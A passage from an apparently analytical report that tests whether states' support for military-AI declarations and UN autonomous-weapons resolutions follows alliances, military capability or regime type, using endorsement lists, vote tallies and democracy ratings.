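| Political Declaration, November 2023 | United States | 29 of 31 | 15 of 161 | 141 |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, 2026 | Spain | 24 of 31 | 21 of 161 | 23 |

The ratio of 141 is fragile because only two allies, Norway and Poland, did not endorse the American text. If one of them had, the ratio would have doubled. The shares of states that endorsed are a better guide, at 94 per cent of NATO members and 9 per cent of other states.

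In March 2024, when 53 countries had endorsed the declaration, a senior State Department official told Breaking Defense that the list was "not a US-NATO 'usual suspects' list". The newcomers support this claim. Breaking Defense mentions Bahrain, New Zealand and Ukraine, and Depp adds the Dominican Republic, none of which belongs to NATO. By October 2024 the total was close to 60, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024). But nearly all of NATO had joined by November 2023, so later endorsements had to come almost entirely from outside the alliance. Of the 46 states on that first full list, 30 are now NATO members, and Australia, Japan and South Korea also have defence treaties with Washington.

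The alliance view explains the declaration's early history less well. Depp recounts that no other state publicly joined the first American draft, which appeared in February 2023. Endorsements came only after months of negotiation over the wording. The United States dropped a sentence on human control over nuclear weapons because many prospective signatories thought that agreeing to limit those weapons would legitimise them. Many of these governments were American allies, but their support still depended on the text.

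Endorsements fell in 2026, and several delegates in A Coruña told reporters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). This explanation supports the alliance view because it concerns relations between states, not the declaration's text. But Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, according to The Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*. Both reasons may have mattered, perhaps for different countries.

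### The Artemis Accords as a comparison

Another way to separate loyalty to a sponsor from opinions about AI is to look at a text from the same sponsor on a different subject. The Artemis Accords, which NASA and the State Department launched in 2020, are non-binding principles for space exploration, covering matters such as transparency, emergency assistance and space debris. They apply only to civil activities, and any country may sign, as SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* explains. If the states that endorsed the Political Declaration also tend to sign the Accords, a shared view of military AI cannot explain the overlap.

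By the end of November 2023, 33 states had signed, according to NASA's *List of the Signatories by Date*. By late October 2026 the total was 78. The comparison below covers the 192 UN members other than the United States.

| Group | Signed the Accords by end of November 2023 | Signed by late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 44 endorsers of the Political Declaration, November 2023 | 16 (36%) | 38 (86%) |
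| 148 other UN members | 16 (11%) | 39 (26%) |

The later signatures are the better test because they came after the declaration. In November 2023, 28 of its endorsers had not yet signed the Accords, and 22 of them (79 per cent) did so over the next three years. Of the 132 states that had joined neither text, 23 (17 per cent) signed in the same period. A government's decision on the declaration was therefore a good predictor of its later decision on the Accords.

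NATO membership explains only part of this overlap. Of the 15 endorsers outside the alliance, 11 have signed the Accords, including Armenia, Morocco and Singapore. Only 37 of the 146 non-members that have not endorsed are signatories.

The prediction is much weaker in the other direction. Of the 77 states that have signed the Accords alongside the United States, 39 were not on the November 2023 list for the Political Declaration. They include Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Mexico, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, all of which had already signed the Accords, also an American text, when the State Department published that list.

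One possible reason is that the Accords offer more in return. When Türkiye became the 71st signatory in August 2026, NASA's administrator said the agency had invited every signatory to contribute to its planned Moon base, for example with hardware or scientific instruments (NASA 2026). Endorsers of the Political Declaration could expect conferences, workshops and wargames. Another possible reason is that these governments had reservations about military AI, or about an American text on it. Under either explanation, good relations with Washington made endorsement more likely but did not guarantee it.

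A newer American project, Pax Silica, also attracts states from outside the declaration. Washington launched it in December 2025 to promote cooperation on the minerals, energy and computer chips that AI requires. It began with seven signatories: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. By August 2026 it had 25, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) names 19 member states besides the United States. Ten of them were on the 2023 list for the Political Declaration, and the other nine include India, Israel, Kazakhstan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Those nine joined a US-led group that offered commercial benefits, so their absence from the 2023 list cannot mean that they avoid all American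 initiatives.

### A resolution that Russia drafted

If the sponsor matters, a mild text from an unpopular sponsor should do badly. In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, voted on a Russian draft about AI governance. The draft confirmed the UN as a forum where governments can discuss how civilian AI might help development. It passed by 79 votes to 57. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea as co-sponsors and reports that the full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

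Kommersant reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on a UN press release, gives 47. The higher figure fits attendance better, because it brings the total to 183 states, the same number as in the committee's vote on sand and dust storms at about the same time. With 42 abstentions, the total would be 178. The figure of 47 could still be a copying error, because the committee's vote on trade also had 47 abstentions. Under either count, fewer than half of the participating states voted yes. The draft passed because the Assembly's rules count only yes and no votes towards a majority.

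EconoTimes reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay opposed the draft. Ireland spoke against it for the European Union, and Canada did so for itself, Australia and New Zealand. If all 27 EU members voted no, these states account for 36 of the 57 votes against. Mexico voted in favour, and Zambia abstained.

The Russian draft won far less support than other AI texts. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, drafted by the United States, by consensus (王, 2026, *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议*, a Chinese news report). A year before the Russian vote, the Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI won 163 votes in committee. The Russian draft got fewer than half as many, on a less sensitive subject. Kommersant reports that the draft left out military uses entirely and called for respect for human rights throughout the life of AI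 systems, language that Western governments normally support.

Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy envoy to the UN, accused Western states of using pretexts to delay important decisions, but the draft's opponents gave other reasons. Ireland argued that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks had begun. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Canada called its group's objections mainly procedural.

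These objections may be sincere. A government that wants the UN to play a limited role in AI could oppose the text whoever wrote it, and Russia's authorship may have made others suspect a hidden purpose. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no guaranteed funds to take part in the next global dialogue on AI. Rivalry with the sponsor does not always lead to a divided vote. China drafted a resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus in July 2024. The vote on Russia's text is therefore good evidence that camps form around some sponsors, but weak evidence that the sponsor alone decides the outcome. A clean test would need two sponsors to propose the same text.

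### What allies share besides an alliance

Allies resemble one another in ways that could produce these patterns even if none of them followed Washington. Most NATO members have similar legal commitments, so a declaration on legal reviews and accountable commanders may require little new from them. Most are rich enough to have defence officials who can attend summits and work on AI policy. Many also see Russia as a threat, and so have a reason to prefer principles that leave room for AI-enabled weapons over a ban.

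The endorsements of EU members outside NATO support this objection. Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta all endorsed both the Political Declaration and the Pathways to Action. They have no defence treaty with the United States, but they share laws and regular diplomatic coordination with the NATO members around them, and have similar income levels. Poland is also hard for the alliance view to explain, because it borders Russia and depends heavily on American protection but appears on neither the November 2023 list nor Spain's.

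Supporters of the alliance view can reply that a different lead government attracted a partly different group of endorsers. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Slovakia endorsed the American declaration in 2023 but are not on Spain's list. Their laws, wealth and neighbours changed little in between, so those factors cannot easily explain the difference. Ten states outside NATO, including Chile, Ghana, Kenya, Pakistan and Switzerland, are on Spain's list but were not on the American one in November 2023.

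That reply is only partly convincing, because the text changed along with its sponsor. The Pathways to Action is more concrete than the Political Declaration in places, and a defence ministry could have accepted one and doubted the other. Relations between the United States and Europe had also changed. Comparing states with similar regime types and military capability can narrow the possible explanations, but this requires more than two lists of endorsing states.

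At A Coruña, 24 of the United States' 31 NATO allies endorsed a document that the United States had declined to endorse. This is the strongest evidence that allies do not simply follow Washington. If those 24 governments were following anyone, it was probably one another, in which case the endorsement lists reflect membership of a mainly European group more than loyalty to the United States.

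## The view that endorsement follows military capability

The United States did not endorse the Pathways to Action, but 24 of its allies did, and these allies differ from it in how much military AI they build. Supporters of the capability view argue that such differences explain most of the voting and endorsement record. They say governments back limits on weapons they do not have, resist limits on weapons they are building, and care less about a text's sponsor than about its possible effects on their own armed forces.

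Votes on other weapons lend this view some support, because governments change sides when the weapon changes, favouring limits where they are behind. China and Russia each withheld support from the autonomous weapons resolutions of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Yet in 2008 they proposed a treaty against placing weapons in outer space, and the United Nations reported that in December 2025 the General Assembly urged early work on an updated draft by 123 votes to 52. On the same day the United States, the leading military power in space, joined Israel in casting the only votes against a broader resolution on an arms race there. The pattern is suggestive at best, since Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a missile test in 2021 and may value its proposal mainly as a way to embarrass Washington.

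### The prisoner's dilemma

At the A Coruña summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" in which they wanted responsible restrictions on military AI but did not want to limit themselves compared with their adversaries, according to Dawn.

The term comes from game theory. Suppose a government has one rival and rates the possible outcomes of an arms race in autonomous weapons as follows:

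- 4 if it builds the weapons and the rival does not
- 3 if neither builds them
- 2 if both build them
- 1 if only the rival builds them

If the rival holds back, the government gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If the rival builds, the government gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Building is the better choice either way, so both governments build and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back.

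A rule against the weapons helps only if a government expects its rival to keep it. Let R be the value of mutual restraint, P the value of having no rule, S the value of keeping the rule while the rival breaks it, and p the chance that the rival breaks it. Joining and keeping the rule beats having no rule when:

(1 − p)·R + p·S > P, which is the same as p < (R − P)/(R − S)

The next table applies this to three invented states.

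| State | R | P | S | Joins if the chance of cheating is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no programme and no prospect of one | 3 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Evenly matched with its rival | 3 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Expects to win an arms race | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | It never joins |

A state with no programme faces an armed rival both when there is no rule and when the rival breaks one, so its payoffs in those two cases, P and S, are equal. Any chance that the rival will comply therefore makes the rule worth having. An evenly matched state benefits from the rule only if the rival is more likely than not to comply. A state that expects to win the race prefers it even to a rule that everyone would keep, so better inspections would not change its preference.

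The model has only one rival, whose behaviour does not depend on what the first state does. It omits the stigma a treaty can attach to a weapon, even among states that never joined. It also omits arms sales, through which a government without a programme can buy drones and move closer to the position of the evenly matched state.

The chance that rivals will ignore a rule helps to explain some votes by states that are not leading developers. The UN General Assembly's roll call for the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons shows Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine among the 15 abstentions. Romania borders Ukraine, and the other five border Russia, which voted no and had already rejected both a treaty and a moratorium. These governments had reason to think it almost certain that Russia would ignore a rule. Five of the six belong to NATO, but they were not following the United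 States, which supported the resolution along with the United Kingdom and France. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland also moved to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of the threat from Russia. Finland and Norway also border Russia but voted yes on the 2024 resolution, so a shared border did not by itself determine how a state voted.

Brekelmans said Russia and China were moving so fast that it was urgent both to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use. The Pathways to Action at A Coruña let the Netherlands do both, since it did not require the country to give up any weapon.

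### Why the prediction depends on the text

A capable state can welcome one text and resist another without changing its preferences. The responsible-use declarations are easy for it to endorse because they do not require it to give up any weapons. Endorsement may even help it. A government that has endorsed principles on legal review and accountable command can cite them when critics attack its programme, and it can use the Seoul document's paragraph on innovation as a further argument for continuing.

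The military AI resolutions place a slightly greater burden on states because they set up a process, though the direct expense is trivial. The UN secretariat estimated that the three days of exchanges in Geneva would require $77,600 in extra resources, mostly for interpretation and meeting services, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). Russia's delegate complained that governments could hold a similar discussion in an existing UN body at no additional cost. But Russia is unlikely to have voted no over $77,600, so if capability explains its vote, it must have been worried about what the exchanges could lead to.

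The autonomous weapons resolutions carry a greater risk for states that build such weapons. The 2025 text looked ahead to negotiations, which could end in a ban. If capability drives positions, leading developers should endorse the declarations about as often as other states, or more often, but break with the majority more often as a text comes closer to a treaty on weapons they are building.

### How to measure capability

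Researchers have no direct measure of a state's capability in military AI, so they use substitutes, each of which leaves something out.

Military spending is the easiest measure of military capability to find. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put American spending in 2024 at about $997 billion and Türkiye's at about $25 billion. But these totals include salaries, pensions and fuel, and are a poor guide to a state's drones or software. France and Ukraine each spent about $65 billion that year, while Ukraine was using drones on a scale no French force had attempted.

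Lists of drone and autonomous weapon programmes are a more direct measure of military AI capability, but governments keep many programmes secret and manufacturers have a commercial reason to exaggerate how autonomous their products are. What belongs on the lists also depends on the disputed definition of an autonomous weapon. Israel's Harpy, which circles until it detects a radar signal and then dives at the source, has been in service for decades and counts as autonomous under some definitions but not others.

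Campaigners' lists can also mislead as measures of capability if they include only states that dissented. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) names China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye as heavy investors in autonomous weapons, but its list is drawn only from the 15 states that voted no or abstained in December 2023. The United States and South Korea also invest heavily but were not among those 15, so they could not appear. A study that used this list to measure capability would find that every capable state had dissented.

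Arms exports show which governments have an industry that would lose customers under a ban. Türkiye, for example, has sold armed drones to dozens of countries. Export figures leave out states that keep the weapons they make. Ukraine and India were the world's largest and second-largest importers of major weapons in 2020–24, but both have large drone programmes. The standard figures, which cover major weapons, also leave out most small drones and nearly all software.

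Measuring capability by current use in war identifies the governments that a ban would affect immediately. But it misses states that are developing military AI in peacetime, such as China and South Korea, and it partly reflects whether a state has been attacked.

Possession of nuclear weapons is the clearest measure of military capability because only nine states have them, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. It is a poor measure of AI capability in general, but it is suitable for studying support for a resolution about AI in nuclear command.

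### The ten leading developers

The table compares capability with six acts for ten states that most accounts place among the leading developers. The spending figures are the Stockholm institute's estimates for 2024, and "at war" means engaged in large-scale fighting that year. The 2024 vote and the vote on nuclear command took place in the full Assembly. The 2025 votes on autonomous weapons and military AI took place in the First Committee.

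| State | Capability | Autonomous weapons, 2024 then 2025 | Military AI, 2025 | AI in nuclear command, 2025 | On Political Declaration list, November 2023 | REAIM Pathways, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $997bn, nuclear | Yes, then no | No | No | Yes | No |
| China | $314bn, nuclear | Abstained twice | Yes | Did not vote no | No | No |
| Russia | $149bn, nuclear, at war | No twice | No | No | No | No |
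| India | $86bn, nuclear | Abstained, then yes | Yes | Did not vote no | No | No |
| United Kingdom | $82bn, nuclear | Yes twice | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| France | $65bn, nuclear | Yes twice | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ukraine | $65bn, at war | Abstained, then did not vote | Yes | Did not vote no | No, joined by March 2024 | Yes |
| South Korea | $48bn | Yes twice | Yes | Did not vote no | Yes | Yes |
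| Israel | $47bn, nuclear, at war | Abstained, then no | No | No | No | No |
| Türkiye | $25bn | Abstained twice | Yes | Did not vote no | Yes | Yes |

The best evidence for the capability view comes from comparing these ten states with all other UN members. For the votes, the next table counts only states that took part. The row on military AI uses the committee total of 166–5–5 from Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The UN roll call has three fewer yes votes, but the percentage is the same.

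| Act | Ten developers | Other UN members |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the Pathways to Action, 2026 | 5 of 10 (50%) | 40 of 183 (22%) |
| Voted no or abstained on military AI, 2025 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 7 of 166 (4%) |
| Voted no or abstained on autonomous weapons, 2024 | 6 of 10 (60%) | 12 of 174 (7%) |
| Voted no or abstained on autonomous weapons, 2025 | 5 of 9 (56%) | 8 of 160 (5%) |

Developers were more likely than other states to endorse the declaration, and far more likely to withhold support from the UN texts. The gap is wider on autonomous weapons than on military AI in general, as the capability view implies. No developer that endorsed the Pathways sponsored the 2025 autonomous weapons text, and four of the five developers that did not endorse the Pathways voted against the text or abstained.

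With only ten states on the list, one changed vote moves a percentage by ten points, and the result could depend on which states are included. Adding Iran, Germany and Japan leaves seven of 13 developers withholding support in 2024, against 11 of 171 other states, so the gap remains after at least that change. As with the NATO comparison, differences in attendance may inflate the gap for the Pathways, since states that can afford weapons programmes can also more easily afford to send delegations.

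Spending was a poor predictor of how the ten voted. In 2024 the United States, the largest spender, voted yes, as did three states in the middle of the list, while China, near the top, and Türkiye, at the bottom, abstained. Involvement in a major war was a better predictor, since Russia voted no and Israel and Ukraine abstained. Three states are too few to establish a rule, but a government whose soldiers depend on drones has a reason to avoid texts that might lead to limits on drones.

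Speeches offer some direct evidence of motive. Before the 2025 vote on military AI, Russia's delegate repeated his country's 2023 argument that the technology can reduce errors and called it unacceptable to exaggerate the risks, according to UN Transcripts. A government protecting its programmes would probably make this argument. But he also objected that "responsible use" was an exclusively Western approach, that the text applied human rights law to military AI, and that it promoted the REAIM summits, which he considered insufficiently inclusive. Those objections concern rivalry and control of the process, and a state with no AI programme could have raised them.

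Iran's speech complicates the claim that weaker states want limits. Its delegate defended an "inalienable right" of all states to develop new technologies, said a few countries must not monopolise them, and objected to "responsible application" as selective and restrictive. A government that is behind but hopes to catch up may fear that the leading states will write rules to preserve their advantage. A measure of capability therefore has to include what a government expects to have in ten years, which no outsider can measure well.

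Pakistan fits the simpler version better. It spends a small fraction of what India spends on its armed forces, and it voted for the autonomous weapons resolutions in 2024 and 2025, as a state would if it expected to lose an arms race. India withheld support in 2023 and 2024.

### The vote on AI in nuclear command

Resolution 80/23, which the General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025, offers a test of the argument using nuclear weapons, a capability that is easy to count. The demand for human control in its first operative paragraph covers all nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026).

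Klare calls the resolution the Assembly's first attempt to deal with these risks. He writes that many experts, including former military officials, worry that false or corrupted data could enter an AI system that advises commanders and lead them into a hasty launch. The resolution encourages states to study such dangers together and calls on nuclear-armed states to take immediate steps to ensure that humans have ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons.

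The First Committee approved the text by 115 votes to 8 and the Assembly by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions each time. In the Assembly, six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted no, but only three of the other 184 UN members did.

France and the United Kingdom provide the most useful comparison. In the same session, both voted for the resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI. Their alliances, political systems and wealth did not change between the votes, so none of these alone can explain why they accepted two texts and rejected a third. Unlike the other two, the third text dealt with weapons both countries already have. Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, the other four nuclear-armed opponents, are less useful for comparison because they also voted against the other two resolutions.

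However, the votes probably reflect states' views on nuclear disarmament more than their views on AI. The Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command received 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. On the same day, a resolution supporting the treaty that bans nuclear weapons received 119 votes in favour, 45 against and 12 abstentions. Many states that have no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's arsenal may have voted against the treaty resolution and abstained on the AI one. If so, a state's own capability explains most of the votes against the AI resolution, and its alliances explain many of the abstentions.

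China, India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons but did not vote against the resolution. In November 2024 the Chinese and American presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement does not explain China's position, because the United States voted against the resolution a year later. France and the United Kingdom had made a similar commitment and also voted against it. China and India have both pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, and a government that plans only to retaliate may see less value in automating a fast launch. Pakistan has made no such pledge, so this cannot explain all three positions.

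### Cases that do not fit

South Korea has hosted a REAIM summit, sponsors the military AI resolutions and voted for the autonomous weapons texts in 2024 and 2025. If capability decided whether states endorse, it should be reluctant to take part, because it faces North Korea across a heavily armed border, exports weapons and has developed a robotic sentry gun for that border.

Supporters of the capability view can reply that South Korea leads on the texts that constrain it least. Its summits and resolutions concern responsible use, and a government that drafts a text can keep out anything it would not accept. Its delegate spoke of turning the changes that AI brings into "opportunities for the international community" when he introduced the 2025 resolution, and his Dutch colleague promised a gradual approach. South Korea did not draft the autonomous weapons text, and it voted yes overall but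 abstained on two of the 11 paragraphs. Those abstentions are consistent with this argument, but a government that sincerely wanted good rules and doubted some of the wording would have voted the same way.

France and the United Kingdom are harder cases, because apart from their votes on nuclear command they have supported almost everything. Both are major arms producers, and both voted for resolutions that could lead to negotiations on autonomous weapons. This fits the capability view only if their support would end once a binding rule came within reach. There is some evidence from the Geneva talks of November 2026 that it would. BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a very short summary of a Guardian report, lists the United Kingdom, France and Germany alongside the United States as states that resisted being bound. The Jerusalem Post's *States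 agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names only Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents. Both accounts may be right, since a government can accept talks while refusing to promise that they will produce a treaty. But the evidence that France and the United Kingdom resisted is one secondhand sentence, which does not show whether they objected to any binding rule or only to committing themselves so early.

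This view also has difficulty explaining changes over time, because votes can change in a year while capability grows slowly. The United States switched its vote on autonomous weapons from yes to no between 2024 and 2025, although its armed forces had much the same systems and plans. India switched from no to yes between 2023 and 2025, and nothing suggests that it was giving up its drone programmes. Capability may affect how much a government has at stake, but something else decided the vote in both countries.

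Military capability also does little to explain the smaller dissenters. Fiji and Nicaragua abstained in 2024, and Burundi voted no in the Assembly in 2025. None of them is a significant developer of autonomous weapons.

The many yes votes from states without programmes are weaker evidence for the capability view than they seem. These states have reason to want limits on weapons that only others possess, but the Dutch delegate acknowledged in 2025 that some governments were still developing their national approaches. A yes vote from one of those governments does not show that it would accept a treaty that barred it from buying such weapons later.

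## The view that endorsement follows regime type and humanitarian commitments

In December 2025 Burundi voted against the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, which Costa Rica had sponsored. Neither country is a significant developer of these weapons. Supporters of a third view attribute such differences to countries' political systems and humanitarian commitments. Costa Rica has free elections, strong courts and no standing army, and its diplomats have campaigned for disarmament for decades. Burundi has neither free elections nor independent courts.

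The view combines two claims that need separate tests. One is that democracies endorse more often than autocracies. The other is that states that have joined humanitarian arms treaties, such as the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, endorse more often whatever their political system. The two groups overlap only partly. The United States and South Korea are democracies that have joined neither treaty. Mexico and the Philippines have joined both, but a leading index classifies them as autocracies.

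### Four domestic mechanisms

Courts and parliaments can make an endorsement embarrassing to ignore, even though it creates no legal duty and no judge can enforce it directly. The Pathways to Action, for example, invites states to keep audit trails for AI systems. If a government that endorsed it then carries out an AI-assisted strike that kills civilians, opposition politicians can demand the audit trail, a parliamentary committee can question the official responsible, and a lawyer for the victims can cite the endorsement as evidence of what the government considered proper care. Autocrats rarely face this kind of scrutiny. Parliaments can also start the process, as the Dutch parliament did with the 2021 motion that led to the first REAIM summit.

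This mechanism better explains why democracies might keep their promises than why they would make more of them. A government that expects hard questions at home may refuse to sign a declaration that a government expecting none could sign. Scrutiny at home therefore goes with more endorsements only if democracies already intend to follow most of the practices in a declaration. That is plausible for the responsible-use declarations, since legal reviews and accountable commanders are already standard in many democratic armed forces.

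Public opinion is a second possible influence. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports a December 2020 Ipsos poll in which 62 per cent of respondents opposed the use of autonomous weapons, 21 per cent supported it and 17 per cent were unsure. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition that Human Rights Watch co-founded, commissioned the poll. An earlier survey, reported in the coalition's *Global poll shows 61% oppose Killer Robots*, gave almost the same result.

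Public opinion alone can hardly explain governments' positions. According to Stop Killer Robots, majorities opposed autonomous weapons in Russia (58 per cent), the United Kingdom (56), the United States (55), China (53) and Israel (53). Russians were slightly more opposed than Americans or Israelis, yet their government has been the most consistent opponent of any new rule. The British, American and Israeli governments have not backed a ban either, which counts against the reply that only democracies have to listen to voters. Public opposition may also be less firm than these polls suggest. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that support depended on context in experiments in the United States, which raises doubts about whether opposition reflects deep moral conviction. Respondents were also judging the weapons themselves, and the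 declarations do not ban any.

A third mechanism is the experience of foreign ministry staff. Some ministries have staff who have spent their careers on disarmament, know the campaign groups and the Red Cross, and treat new humanitarian texts as routine work. Ireland led the talks on a 2022 declaration about explosive weapons, and Austria leads the autonomous weapons resolutions. Such a tradition can outlast a change of government and does not require a democracy.

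The last mechanism is that autocracies have more to fear from scrutiny. The Political Declaration asks states to publish information, and the Pathways to Action invites them to keep incident reports. The clearest evidence comes from the 2023 committee vote on a paragraph of the autonomous weapons text. The paragraph merely noted a Human Rights Council resolution that the council had adopted by consensus a year earlier. Five states still voted against the paragraph and, according to the United Nations, China, Iran, Israel, Nicaragua, Niger, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Türkiye abstained. On the index described below, Israel is the only democracy among these 13 states.

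Yet most autocracies do not behave this way. No state voted against the same resolution's paragraph praising the work of civil society groups, and only 12 abstained. In the Assembly's 2025 vote on military AI, seven of the UN's 87 autocracies voted no or abstained.

### Classifying the endorsers

The regime classification here comes from the Regimes of the World index in the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). The index sorts countries into four types. Closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections for the executive. Electoral autocracies hold them, but with too little freedom of expression and association or insufficiently fair voting. Electoral democracies have free and fair multiparty elections, and liberal democracies also have courts and legislatures that constrain the executive and protect civil liberties.

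The table uses V-Dem's ratings for 2025 and the 45 endorsers listed by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It leaves out places V-Dem rates that are not UN members, such as Taiwan and Kosovo. V-Dem does not rate 21 small UN members, none of which endorsed.

| Regime type, 2025 | Endorsers of the Pathways to Action | Share of the 45 | Share of all UN members of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 21 | 47% | 21 of 30 (70%) |
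| Electoral democracy | 15 | 33% | 15 of 55 (27%) |
| Electoral autocracy | 8 | 18% | 8 of 54 (15%) |
| Closed autocracy | 1 | 2% | 1 of 33 (3%) |

Democracies make up 36 of the 45 endorsers (80 per cent), although they are about half of the UN members that V-Dem rates. About 42 per cent of democracies endorsed, compared with 10 per cent of autocracies.

Measurement error barely affects this result. V-Dem marks countries whose scores are close enough to a boundary that they could belong on the other side. Among the endorsers, Kenya might be an autocracy and Albania a democracy, so the democratic total could range from 35 to 37. The boundaries are more debatable. In a commentary in the same report, four of the project's principal investigators call them arbitrary and warn that countries in the same category may differ greatly.

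The gap between liberal and electoral democracies is the best evidence for the first mechanism, since liberal democracies have stronger courts and legislatures. But 17 of the 30 liberal democracies belong to the European Union, whose members often coordinate their positions. Hungary, the only EU member that V-Dem classes as an autocracy, also endorsed. Most liberal democracies are also rich, so they could more easily send a delegation to A Coruña.

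Research on older votes gives similar results. Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on democracy and state support for arms control* summarises a study by Tobias Risse, who hand-coded 1,178 UN resolutions and used votes from 1994 to 2016 to estimate how strongly each state favours arms control. Democracies supported conventional arms control more than other states did, regardless of who proposed it. He found no overall link between democracy and support for nuclear arms control, because democracies favoured proposals from fellow democracies and were less supportive of others. His data end before the first AI resolutions, but the 2025 vote on AI in nuclear command resembles his nuclear result. Five of the nine states that voted no were democracies: Argentina, France, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States.

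### Classifying the votes on autonomous weapons

Nine states voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons at least once between 2023 and 2025. Seven of them are autocracies on V-Dem's ratings for 2025: Belarus, Burundi, India, Mali, Niger, North Korea and Russia. The other two, Israel and the United States, are electoral rather than liberal democracies.

The pattern changes when abstentions are counted. The next table, which again uses the 2025 ratings, shows how many of the states that withheld support were democracies. The 2023 row gives the committee vote. Only four states voted no in the Assembly that December, according to Arab News' *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023), because Niger did not repeat its committee vote against the text.

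| Vote | Democracies voting no | Democracies abstaining | All democracies withholding support | All autocracies withholding support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, committee | 0 of 5 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 85 (1%) | 12 of 87 (14%) |
| 2024, Assembly | 0 of 3 | 8 of 15 | 8 of 85 (9%) | 10 of 87 (11%) |
| 2025, Assembly | 2 of 6 | 2 of 7 | 4 of 85 (5%) | 9 of 87 (10%) |

In 2023 regime type separated the two camps almost perfectly. In 2024 it hardly did, because eight democracies abstained. Five were NATO members in eastern Europe, including Estonia and Poland, and Human Rights Watch also lists Argentina, Fiji and Israel. Estonia has the fifth-highest score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, so weak institutions cannot explain its abstention. By 2025, after the text had changed but their political systems had not, Estonia, Fiji, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania no longer abstained on the resolution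 as a whole.

Whether India's no vote in 2023 is an exception to the regime-type view depends on which democracy index is used. Many people would call India the largest democracy to oppose the resolution, and the Economist Intelligence Unit has long rated it a "flawed democracy", but V-Dem rates it an electoral autocracy. Counting India as a democracy would raise the democratic share of the nine states from 22 to 33 per cent.

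The United States is an exception on either index. V-Dem classed it as a liberal democracy when it backed the 2023 and 2024 resolutions. It lost that status in 2025, the year it voted no, as its Liberal Democracy Index score fell from 0.75 to 0.57. The timing fits the regime-type view, but the American score is still level with that of Greece, which voted yes and endorsed the Pathways to Action. A change of president could also have caused both the lower score and the new vote.

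### Landmines, cluster munitions and explosive weapons

The treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a poor test of the second claim because so many states have joined it. Before several European states began to leave in 2025, about five in six UN members belonged, and the share among endorsers was almost the same, at 39 of 45 (87 per cent). The cluster munitions treaty has fewer members and is a slightly better test, since about 70 per cent of the endorsers have joined it, compared with a little over half of all UN members.

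UN speeches show why a state's treaty record may not match its position on autonomous weapons. In 2023 Cuba abstained on the landmine resolution, and its delegate said that American hostility entitled it to keep using mines for defence. Two years later the UN General Assembly document listed Cuba among the 21 sponsors of the draft on autonomous weapons. Egypt abstained in 2023 on the resolutions about landmines, cluster munitions and the arms trade, partly because states had negotiated the first two treaties outside the UN. It voted for the text on autonomous weapons, and its delegate said that an algorithm must never fully control a decision to kill.

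A closer comparison is the 2022 declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, which, like the REAIM texts, is non-binding and open to endorsement by any state. States that endorse it promise to adopt policies that reduce harm to civilians, including restricting or refraining from the use of such weapons, "as appropriate", when that use may be expected to harm civilians. This commitment is more demanding for armed forces in wartime than the REAIM documents are, though each government decides what is appropriate.

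*List of endorsing states* (2022), from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, names 83 endorsers as of 18 November 2022, including two that are not UN members, the Holy See and Palestine. Of the 45 states that later endorsed the Pathways to Action, 39 (87 per cent) were already on the Irish list. The other six are Armenia, Ghana, Pakistan, Panama, Singapore and Ukraine.

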